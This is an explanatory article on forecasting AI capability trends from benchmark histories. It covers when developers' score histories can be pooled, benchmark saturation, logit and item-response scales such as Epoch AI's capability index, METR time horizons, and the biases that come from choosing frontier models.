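# Forecasting AI capability trends from benchmark histories, and when histories can be pooled

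## Benchmark histories, trend lines and what it means to pool them

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The scores of successive models, in order of release date, make up a benchmark history. Forecasters fit a line to this history and extend it to estimate how capable later models will be.

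Most of these histories are short. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a handful of notable models a year, and a single benchmark seldom stays useful for long. Forecasters therefore often pool data from several groups (developers, benchmarks or periods), which means they estimate one set of trend parameters for all of them. Pooling bases each estimate on more observations, but the forecaster has to assume that the groups follow the same trend. If that assumption is badly wrong, the extra data make the forecast worse.

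### Scores, saturation and the frontier

A benchmark can distinguish between models for only a limited time because its scores have a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, good and extremely good models both score 100%, and models now pass through the range between very quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 is much better. They find that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

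*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level observed. It measures the first condition by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

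The "nearly half" figure is rather uncertain because it depends on one setting. To stop very large test sets from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as though it had only √n, which increases the estimated noise. With the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band. The ranking of benchmarks is trustworthy, since it hardly changes (a rank correlation of 0.92).

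Near a benchmark's ceiling, equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score, so the trend line flattens even while models keep improving. The worked example here therefore uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks.

A frontier model is one that scored higher than every earlier model when it came out. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores as of 1 September 2026, thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) meet that definition. Ten are OpenAI's, two are Google DeepMind's and one, Claude Fable 5, is Anthropic's. A trend can't be fitted to one point, so a forecaster studying Anthropic can instead count the models that beat all of Anthropic's own earlier ones. Nine of its reasoning models qualify, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.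 By the same rule, OpenAI has ten, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

### Fitting a trend line

The simplest model of a benchmark history is a straight line with some scatter around it:

y = a + bt + e

Here y is a model's score and t is its release date in years. The intercept a is the line's value at t = 0, and the slope b is the number of points gained per year. The error e is the part of the score that the release date does not account for, such as the effect of an unusually large training run or a lucky set of test questions.

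Least squares is the usual way to choose a and b. It picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between the observed scores and the line. The gaps around the chosen line are the residuals, and the sum of their squares is the residual sum of squares (RSS). Dividing the RSS by n − 2, where n is the number of models, estimates the error variance, which describes how widely scores scatter around the trend. Subtracting 2 accounts for estimating both a and b from the same data. For OpenAI's ten scores, the fitted slope is 14.05 points a year and the RSS is 13.1, so the estimated error variance is 13.1 / 8 = 1.64. Its square root, s, is 1.28 points, roughly the typical distance of a model from the line.

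A slope from ten models is itself uncertain, since a different draw of errors would have tilted the line differently. The standard error of the slope measures that uncertainty:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date. For OpenAI the sum under the root is 2.56, so the standard error is 1.28 / 1.60 = 0.80 points a year. Anthropic's slope is 15.45 with a standard error of 1.49, nearly twice as large, because its scores scatter more (s = 1.93) and span a shorter period. These are plain least-squares fits to the published scores. Epoch AI itself fits only the frontier across all developers, and finds 14 points a year for reasoning models.

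The standard error shrinks with more observations, less scatter and a wider spread of dates, as the University of Wisconsin's *Properties of Regression Coefficient Estimators* explains. Doubling the number of models within the same period cuts the standard error by about 30%. If the number doubles because releases continue at the same pace for twice as long, the standard error falls by about 65%. But that requires waiting for new releases, and the option available today is to borrow data from another developer.

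### Four ways to treat two developers

In an invented example, developer A scores 100, 110 and 120 in years 0, 1 and 2, and developer B scores 100, 114 and 128 in years 1, 2 and 3. A forecaster wants to predict each developer's score in year 4.

| Treatment | Slope for A | Slope for B | A in year 4 | B in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line for all | 9.8 | 9.8 | 136.5 | 136.5 |
| Common slope, separate intercepts | 12 | 12 | 146 | 138 |
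| Fully separate lines | 10 | 14 | 140 | 142 |
| Partial pooling (pulled halfway) | 11 | 13 | 143 | 140 |

Fitting one line to all the scores disregards which developer made each model. A common slope with separate intercepts allows one developer to be ahead but assumes both improve at the same rate. With fully separate lines, neither developer's scores affect the other's line. Partial pooling lets the slopes differ but pulls each towards the common slope. The halfway pull in the table is arbitrary, and a real analysis would estimate its strength. Which developer is forecast to lead depends on which treatment is applied to the same six scores.

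In the top row, A improves by 10 points a year and B by 14, but the single line rises by only 9.8. B's scores start lower than A's and come later, so part of the difference between the developers appears as slow progress in the single line. The OpenAI and Anthropic scores show a milder form of the same effect. Fitted separately, their slopes are 14.05 and 15.45 points a year. A common slope with separate intercepts gives 14.61, and one line through all nineteen models gives 13.64, which is lower than either developer's own slope. With the common slope, Anthropic's line runs about 3.6 points below OpenAI's, or about three months behind, and Anthropic's models are on average the later ones.

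Pooling can even obscure a trend that appears in almost every individual history. The *Bayes Rules!* chapter *Hierarchical Models are Exciting* uses 252 race results from 36 runners in their fifties and sixties. A single line fitted to all the results suggests that runners slow by only 0.27 minutes per year of age, with an 80% interval that includes zero. When each runner is fitted separately, almost all of them slow down, and faster than that. In the pooled fit, the differences between quick and slow runners obscured the change within each runner.

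Fitting a separate line to each runner fails in the opposite way. One runner in that data has only five races, in which the times happen to improve with age. A line fitted to those five races alone predicts a still faster time at 62, which contradicts the data from nearly every other runner. Partial pooling pulls that runner's slope back up towards the overall one, by an amount that depends on how much the runners seem to differ. Gelman and Hill's *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models* describes the familiar alternatives as limiting cases of partial pooling. Every group (here, each runner) gets the same value when the variance between groups is zero, and each is estimated separately when it is infinite.

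There is evidence that partial pooling can predict better than full pooling or none. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, estimated radon levels from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties, predicting each measurement from the rest. The typical error was 0.84 with one level for all counties, 0.86 with a separate level for each, and 0.79 with partial pooling. But Gelman had 85 counties from which to estimate how much counties differ. Two AI developers supply only one difference, which is very little to estimate a variance from.

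### What pooling buys and what it costs

Fitting a common slope cuts Anthropic's standard error by nearly half, from 1.49 to 0.78, but OpenAI's only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. As is typical of pooling, almost all of the benefit goes to the developer with the shorter and noisier history.

The cost is bias, meaning an error that does not average out. If the two developers really do improve at different rates, the common slope settles somewhere between the two rates and is wrong for both, however many models come in. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, combines the two:

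mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's true slope is 12 points a year and B's is 16, and that each history gives a slope with a standard error of 3, or a variance of 9. A's separate estimate is unbiased, so its mean squared error is also 9. Pooling two equally informative histories halves the variance to 4.5, but the pooled slope centres on 14, which is 2 too high for A. Its mean squared error for A is therefore 2² + 4.5 = 8.5, slightly lower than that of the separate estimate, even though pooling wrongly assumes that the two slopes are equal. If B's true slope were 18, the bias would be 3 and the pooled estimate's mean squared error would be 13.5, well above 9.

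If the histories with slopes of 12 and 16 ran twice as long at the same pace of release, the variance of the separate estimate would drop from 9 to about 1.1. The variance of the pooled estimate would drop to about 0.6, but its squared bias would still be 4, for a total of 4.6. Separate lines would then be far better, even though nothing about the developers had changed.

*Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024) derives a general result of this kind for forecasts. The error added by estimating each group separately shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the histories, while the error added by ignoring real differences between groups remains even with unlimited data. The proof assumes many groups, and predictors that fluctuate around a stable level. Two developers and a calendar date meet neither assumption, so the result is better treated here as a guide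 than as a theorem. If anything, a time trend makes the bias from ignoring differences more serious, because a slope that is wrong by 2 points a year adds 2 points of error to the forecast with every further year.

### The conditions for pooling

The case for pooling with ordinary least squares rests on five conditions.

1. The groups share the same measure. A gain of five points has to mean the same thing for every model in the data, which fails if the scores come from different tests, or from one test run with different tools and prompts. Even a combined score can hide differences of kind: Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

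2. The groups have the same coefficients. For one line this means the same intercept and the same slope; for a common slope with separate intercepts, only the slope has to match. The Chow test is the standard check. As the invented case showed, a small difference may be worth tolerating when histories are short.

3. The error variance is equal, so that scores scatter about as widely around the line in one group as in another. When it is not, a pooled fit applies one average scatter to everybody, and its prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain a future score with a stated probability) come out too narrow for the erratic developer and too wide for the steady one.

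4. The errors are independent: knowing that one model landed above the line tells you nothing about the next. This is doubtful for AI models, since successive releases from one developer often share data, code and sometimes a base model. Penn State's *Time Series & Autocorrelation* warns that with errors correlated over time the slope stays unbiased but its standard error may be seriously too small. Nineteen models may then carry the information of many fewer.

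5. There is no structural break, a date at which the level or slope of the trend changes. Periods are groups too, and a line fitted across a break pools them. Epoch AI fits 6 points a year to the frontier of models without reasoning and 14 to the frontier of reasoning models. If that change is real, a single line from 2023 to 2026 would give a slope that was too steep for the earlier period and too shallow for the one a forecaster wants to extend.

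## Putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale

Percentages from different benchmarks don't meet the first condition for pooling, a shared measure. Epoch AI publishes scores on three mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (a mock competition paper for strong high-school students) and FrontierMath. Four OpenAI models, the last three at their high-effort setting, scored as follows.

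| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

In 2023, GPT-4 scored near the top of the scale on GSM8K and at the bottom on OTIS Mock AIME. Later OpenAI models could beat its GSM8K score by at most 8 points, however much more capable they became.

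Progress appears to slow on one of the other two benchmarks and speed up on the other. On OTIS Mock AIME, o3 beat o1-mini by 37 points and GPT-5 beat o3 by only 7. On FrontierMath, the corresponding gains were 9 and 17 points. Averaging the two percentages wouldn't help much, because changes in the average come mostly from whichever benchmark has scores in the middle of its range.

### The logit transform

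The usual first remedy is to replace each score p, written as a fraction, with its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p / (1 − p) is the odds of a right answer and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, 88% of 2 and 95% of 3. Equal steps in logits therefore correspond to smaller and smaller steps in percentage points as a score nears 0% or 100%.

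In logits, o3's lead over o1-mini is 1.8 on OTIS Mock AIME and 2.4 on FrontierMath, while GPT-5's lead over o3 is 0.7 and 1.2, respectively. On both benchmarks, o3's improvement on o1-mini is two to three times as large as GPT-5's improvement on o3. The raw scores contradicted each other mostly because percentage scores compress differences near 0% and 100%.

But the logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, and near those ends it magnifies small errors. A score published as 1% could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding. Because of that rounding alone, o3's lead over o1-mini on FrontierMath could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.1 logits.

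The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A score of 40% on the four-option test is only a fifth of the way from 25% to 100%, so its logit should be −1.4 rather than −0.4. A forecaster who knows the floor and ceiling can make this correction.

The most serious limit is that logits from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. A logit of zero means a score of 50% on any benchmark, but 50% on FrontierMath is a very different achievement from 50% on GSM8K. Comparing them requires an estimate of how hard each benchmark is.

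### Estimating capability and difficulty together

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, handles it by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Ho and colleagues apply a close relative of IRT to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns a logit back into a fraction. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty, and it is higher when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

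A prediction takes one line of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150:

0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, and σ(0.97) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)) = 0.72

The model should score about 72% on ARC-AGI. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% there. The equation can also convert a score into an ECI. A score of 90% corresponds to an ECI of about 156 on ARC-AGI and about 173 on WeirdML.

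Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with capability separate similar models well but stay useful for less time. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At the 14 points a year fitted to OpenAI's models, that rise takes eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated all of them from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under a consistent setup. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different tools or prompts for different models.

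The fit again uses least squares, this time to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It does not use release dates or training compute. This matters for forecasting because any trend in capability over time then comes from the scores and is not built in.

The equation fits fairly well on benchmarks with many scores. The average R² (the share of variation in scores that the equation accounts for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The fit is weaker for the newest benchmarks, where almost every model scores near zero and the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

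Standard IRT uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, while this method uses each benchmark's average score. Ho and colleagues chose averages because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Because the method uses averages, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scale, even though the answers would be the same.

### Fixing the zero and the unit, and why benchmarks must share models

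The equation depends only on the product α(C − D), so different values of the three parameters can fit the scores equally well. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. For example, if C is 2, D is 1 and α is 1, the predicted score is σ(1), or 73%. Adding 3 to both C and D leaves the prediction at 73%, and so does halving C and D while doubling α.

Ho and colleagues fix the scale's zero point and unit by choosing one benchmark as a reference. They give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, those models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is worth about 24 ECI points.

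The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A slope of 14 points a year means little to someone who doesn't know how large a point is. The ratio of two slopes is safer because it doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit.

The reference fixes the scale for every benchmark only if the benchmarks share models. If all models from before 2024 were tested on one set of benchmarks and all later models on another, a forecaster could add 10 to every capability and difficulty in the later group without changing any predicted score, so the data would contain no information about how much better the later models were.

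One model that took both sets would fix the later group's position on the scale but not its unit. The forecaster could still stretch the later group around the shared model, doubling every distance from it and halving the benchmark slopes. Fixing both the position and the unit takes at least two shared models of different ability, and more when scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues therefore drop any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Likewise, if Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took largely different tests, a difference between the slopes of their trends could come from the weak link between their sets of scores.

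### Epoch AI's Bayesian version

Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight whether the expected score is 50% or 98%, and whether the benchmark is erratic or steady. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced least squares with a Bayesian model for the ECI. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and uses the data to narrow it. This gives a range of plausible capabilities for each AI model instead of one best value.

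The equation for the expected score, now written μ, is unchanged. The new part is a description of how actual scores scatter around it. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1, with

standard deviation = 2w_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where w_b is a separate noise level for each benchmark, equal to the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If w_b is 0.1, scores typically miss by 10 points when μ is 50%, by 6 when it is 90% and by 2 when it is 99%. In the usual notation the distribution is Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k) with k = (1 − 4w_b²) / 4w_b², which comes to 24 in this case. The ARC-AGI prediction of 72% would then carry a standard deviation of 9 points.

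Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors. Each benchmark's slope comes from a common distribution, and the model estimates that distribution's spread from the data. This is partial pooling across benchmarks, which happens before any comparison between developers and mostly affects benchmarks with few scores.

The priors on capabilities and difficulties are wide and flat, so they do not pull a Claude model's score towards the scores of other Claude models or towards the trend for its release date. The scores can therefore be used later to test whether developers share a trend without assuming the answer.

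After fitting, Epoch AI rescales every plausible set of values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two anchors then have no uncertainty of their own, and every other model's uncertainty range describes its position relative to them. If GPT-5's true lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 10% larger than the estimate, a model at 170 would drop to about 166 and a model at 160 to about 157, and every developer's slope would shrink in the same proportion. Errors in the scores of recent models can therefore be correlated across developers.

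Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. They describe the main gains as better-justified ranges and direct comparisons. For example, under the new model, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

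A one-point shift is not negligible in the worked example, which uses scores from September 2026, because OpenAI's models scatter around their line by only 1.28 points. An uneven shift could change the slope, though a uniform one would not. Past scores can also move without a change of method. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the fit uses all the data jointly, so new results can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the fit has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. A forecaster should save a dated copy of the scores and avoid mixing versions.

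A more technical weakness is that the results depend on how perfect scores are clipped. The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. It arises because the logit of a score goes to infinity as the score approaches 100%. Taken alone, a 100% score on ARC-AGI would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty if it counts as 99.9%, and 44 points above if it counts as 99.99%. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but newer models have more near-perfect scores, so clipping could particularly affect the recent end of a trend.

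### METR's time horizon

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take over it, that the model completes half the time. The underlying curve closely resembles the one for benchmarks:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Log horizon takes the place of capability, and log task time takes the place of difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while the ECI estimates it from the models' own scores.

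With β = 1, the odds of success are h / t. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and two-thirds of half-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Any quoted horizon therefore has to include the required probability.

Ho and colleagues checked how well their capability scale predicts METR's. They fitted a line between capability and log horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, and the conversion was

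time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of about 181 minutes (three hours). Doubling the horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19 capability units, or about 4.5 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was 5 points per doubling. OpenAI's rate of 14 points a year would therefore correspond to roughly three doublings a year.

An R² of 0.85 is well above the median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds because capability and time horizon both rose steadily over the period, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. The test models were also chosen at random from the same years as the others, so the result doesn't show that the conversion holds for later models. In addition, METR's tasks mostly involve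 software. The conversion gives a rough sense of what a ten-point difference in ECI means for time horizon, but it is too loose to turn an ECI forecast into a precise horizon.

### One ability or several

Both scales reduce a model to one number. If models have different strengths as well as different overall ability, that number depends partly on which tests they took. The Claude models were strong on SWE-Bench Verified and weak on GeoBench. Google DeepMind's models showed the opposite pattern. Gemini models did better than the equation predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialise, which seems fair because it comes from only two benchmarks, both chosen because the equation predicts them badly.

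Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of nearly the same data, which supports them. Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks on which models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Two components explained most of the variation, and one of them was close to general capability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", a tendency to be good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

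This pattern could distort a comparison of developers even when it averages out across the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's models score 4 points above their overall ability on coding benchmarks and 4 points below it on everything else. If coding makes up 30% of the evidence, their overall scores are 1.6 points too low. If coding makes up 50% a year later, the error disappears, and the developer appears to have gained 1.6 points more than it did. The slopes fitted to OpenAI and Anthropic differ by only 1.4 points a year. Refitting the index without coding benchmarks would be a reasonable check before treating that difference as real.

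One response is to estimate several abilities for each model. A four-axis Bayesian variant of the index does this, with axes labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. Benchmarks draw on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The variant also includes groups of people as test-takers. People tend to find ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both groups.

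The variant predicted left-out scores far better than a one-number model. But some of that advantage must come from the human test-takers, so it overstates the benefit for comparing AI models with each other. The estimates are also fragile. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the developers assumed that experts are at least as able as non-experts and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

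The assumption about model families is a problem for forecasting trends because it builds an expectation of improvement over time into the scores, and a trend fitted to those scores will partly reflect that expectation. Four numbers may describe a model better than one, but with data this sparse they are less suitable for testing whether developers improve at the same rate.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested the one-number assumption in two ways and got conflicting answers. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The main tests used 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools.

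The structural test estimated how many hidden factors are needed to explain the correlations between scores. Zhu's rule keeps a factor only if it is stronger than random data of the same size would produce. The leading factor had a strength of 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, while the next had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so one factor was enough. Removing the effect of release date from every benchmark did not change this result, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

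Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, which reduced the mean squared error by about a sixth. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks. This advantage held for linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

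Zhu attributes this to the tests having different thresholds. With 96 configurations, a minor ability has to be fairly strong to count as a factor, but a weaker one can still improve predictions slightly. On this reading, there is one main ability and at least one minor one. A single index loses little when used to estimate how far the frontier moved in two years. It is riskier for judging which of two models from the same month is better, or whether two developers' slopes differ by 10%.

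Benchmarks also agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, which alone would make different abilities look like one. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero.

### Whether the scale has natural units

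Even if capability is a single quantity, an index may order models correctly and still get the distances between them wrong. The shape of a trend line depends on those distances, so a straight line shows steady progress only if a rise from 130 to 140 is the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160.

The distances between models on the ECI come from assuming a logistic curve for every benchmark. Under that assumption, moving from 50% to 73% always takes as much extra capability as moving from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves also fit benchmark scores reasonably well, but they would space the models differently. Without an assumption about the curve's exact shape, the scores support little more than a ranking. Whether progress looks linear or accelerating therefore depends as much on the chosen scale as on AI itself.

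The choice of scale can determine whether two developers' histories can be pooled. Suppose developer A's best model rises from 140 to 150 ECI points in a year while developer B's rises from 150 to 160, so their slopes are equal. If 140 points corresponds to a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every 5 points, A goes from one hour to four, a gain of 3 hours, and B goes from four to sixteen, a gain of 12. With the same models and dates, a test for a common slope would pass in ECI points and could fail in hours.

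Hours exist outside the index, but that does not settle which scale to use. METR's 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to horizon, the update from 4.5 to 4.6 would have added more capability than the whole history of AI before it. Few people would accept this, and most forecasters use the logarithm of the horizon, which is roughly linear in the ECI. That choice is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what progress should look like.

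Benchmark designers aim for tasks that current models can almost do, and many of the newer tests involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. A change in the tests could therefore change the slope of the trend line without a matching change in the models, which would distort estimates of acceleration.

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear "in theory", so a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it. It also warns, usefully, that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. It says a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress, but this depends on the linearity that critics dispute, which the index alone cannot establish.

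Many forecasts don't need natural units. A forecast that a model will have an ECI of 160 implies a score of about 96% on ARC-AGI, which anyone can check when the model comes out. If straight-line forecasts on the ECI scale keep predicting benchmark scores accurately, the scale is useful for forecasting whether or not each point represents the same amount of intelligence. Small distortions also matter little over short stretches of the scale, where most smooth changes of scale are nearly linear.

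Comparisons between developers can also avoid depending on the choice of scale by measuring gaps in time. If Anthropic reaches each level of capability three months after OpenAI, the delay is three months on the ECI, in hours, in log hours or on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. On a scale where both trends are straight, a constant delay is equivalent to a common slope. On a curved scale, the slopes may differ even though the delay is constant. Checking whether the delay is growing or shrinking therefore tests for a shared trend regardless of the units, provided that both developers' models have passed through the same range of scores.

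## Choosing which models and scores enter the history

A common scale gives every model a number, but the forecaster still has to decide which numbers to use. That choice alone can create or hide a difference between developers. Epoch AI's ECI table from December 2025 contains fourteen OpenAI reasoning models and seven Claude models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards. Lines fitted to all of them rise by 10.5 points a year for OpenAI and 7.1 for Anthropic. With only the models that beat their own developer's earlier ones, the slopes are 12.1 and 10.4, and the difference between the developers halves from 3.4 points a year to 1.7. (These scores come from an older version of the index, so the slopes are not comparable with those of the worked example.)

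Anthropic's slope changes so much because of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model that came out late in the period and scored lower than the other six. Leaving out Haiku alone raises the slope from 7.1 to 10.8. Excluding it makes sense for measuring how fast Anthropic's best models improve, but not how fast its typical model does. The forecaster should choose a rule that suits the question before seeing the slopes.

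### Four ways to prepare the same scores

Epoch AI prepared each set of scores in four ways for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and reports that its main conclusions hold under all four. The four methods differ quite a bit in how they treat a developer that releases models frequently.

| Preparation | What goes into the fit | Effect on a developer that releases often |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at release | Each model that beat every earlier one | It can supply more points, many of them small steps, and so gets more weight |
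| Named releases | Mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | It supplies more points if it gives each update a new number, even when the update sets no record |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | It gets no extra weight, but its line sits higher because each advance appears sooner |
| Daily interpolated | Daily values on straight lines between successive records | Little effect on weight or level |

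With the daily maximum, a change in how often a developer releases models can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose a developer's capability grows steadily by 14 points a year. In the first year it releases a model every six months, so its best public model is on average 3.5 points behind its actual capability. In the second year it releases monthly, and the average lag falls to 0.6 points. The average daily maximum rises by 16.9 points between the two years, although capability rises by only 14.

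Interpolation removes this error, but it assigns scores to days on which no public model had reached them. It also can't provide scores for the time since the latest record.

Both daily methods overstate how much data there is. Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis had 17 frontier points over four years. Converting these to daily values would produce about 1,460 rows, and the ordinary formula would give a standard error roughly nine times smaller, even though the extra rows add no information.

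### What a running maximum leaves out

All of these preparations except named releases start from a running maximum, the highest score so far. This step reduced the 149 models in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis to those 17 points, discarding some models that scored lower than their predecessors. For example, OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8, but the June version scored 121.9. The next OpenAI model in the table to beat the March score was GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, at 127.3. Up to that model, OpenAI gained about 1.4 points a year measured from the March version, or 6.6 measured from the June version.

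The drop between the two versions may not be real, since their uncertainty ranges overlap from 114.6 to 124.5. The March version may have scored high by luck. If so, a running maximum would keep that score and discard the later one that could have corrected it.

This bias grows with the number of releases. Suppose a developer's models are all equally capable, and their scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be 2.3 points above the true level after five models, 3.1 after ten and 3.7 after twenty. The developer's best score therefore rises even though its models aren't improving, and it rises faster if the developer releases models more often.

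The bias is smaller when models improve a lot, because a much better model sets a record with or without luck. But successive models are often very close. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 Pro counts as a frontier model because it scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, while GPT-5.1 does not because it scored 0.1 points below GPT-5 Pro. METR (2026) cautions that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above it.

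A running maximum also makes neighbouring points dependent. After a lucky score, the next model has to be much better, or lucky too, to enter the data. The errors around the trend line are therefore not independent, which violates the fourth condition for pooling, and later tests have to allow for this.

### Whose frontier, and which models

An industry frontier shows what the best available model can do, but it is a poor basis for comparing developers because a model's inclusion depends on what rivals have released. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, with an ECI of 154.0. Claude Opus 4.5 followed six days later with an ECI of 149.9, so it is absent from the industry frontier, even though it scored 3.5 points higher than Anthropic's previous best model, which was less than two months old.

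Under the industry rule, a developer that is usually slightly behind enters the history only with its exceptional or lucky models, so the worked example uses each developer's own frontier. Each frontier still has the biases of a running maximum, and these may not cancel out when comparing two developers that release models at different rates.

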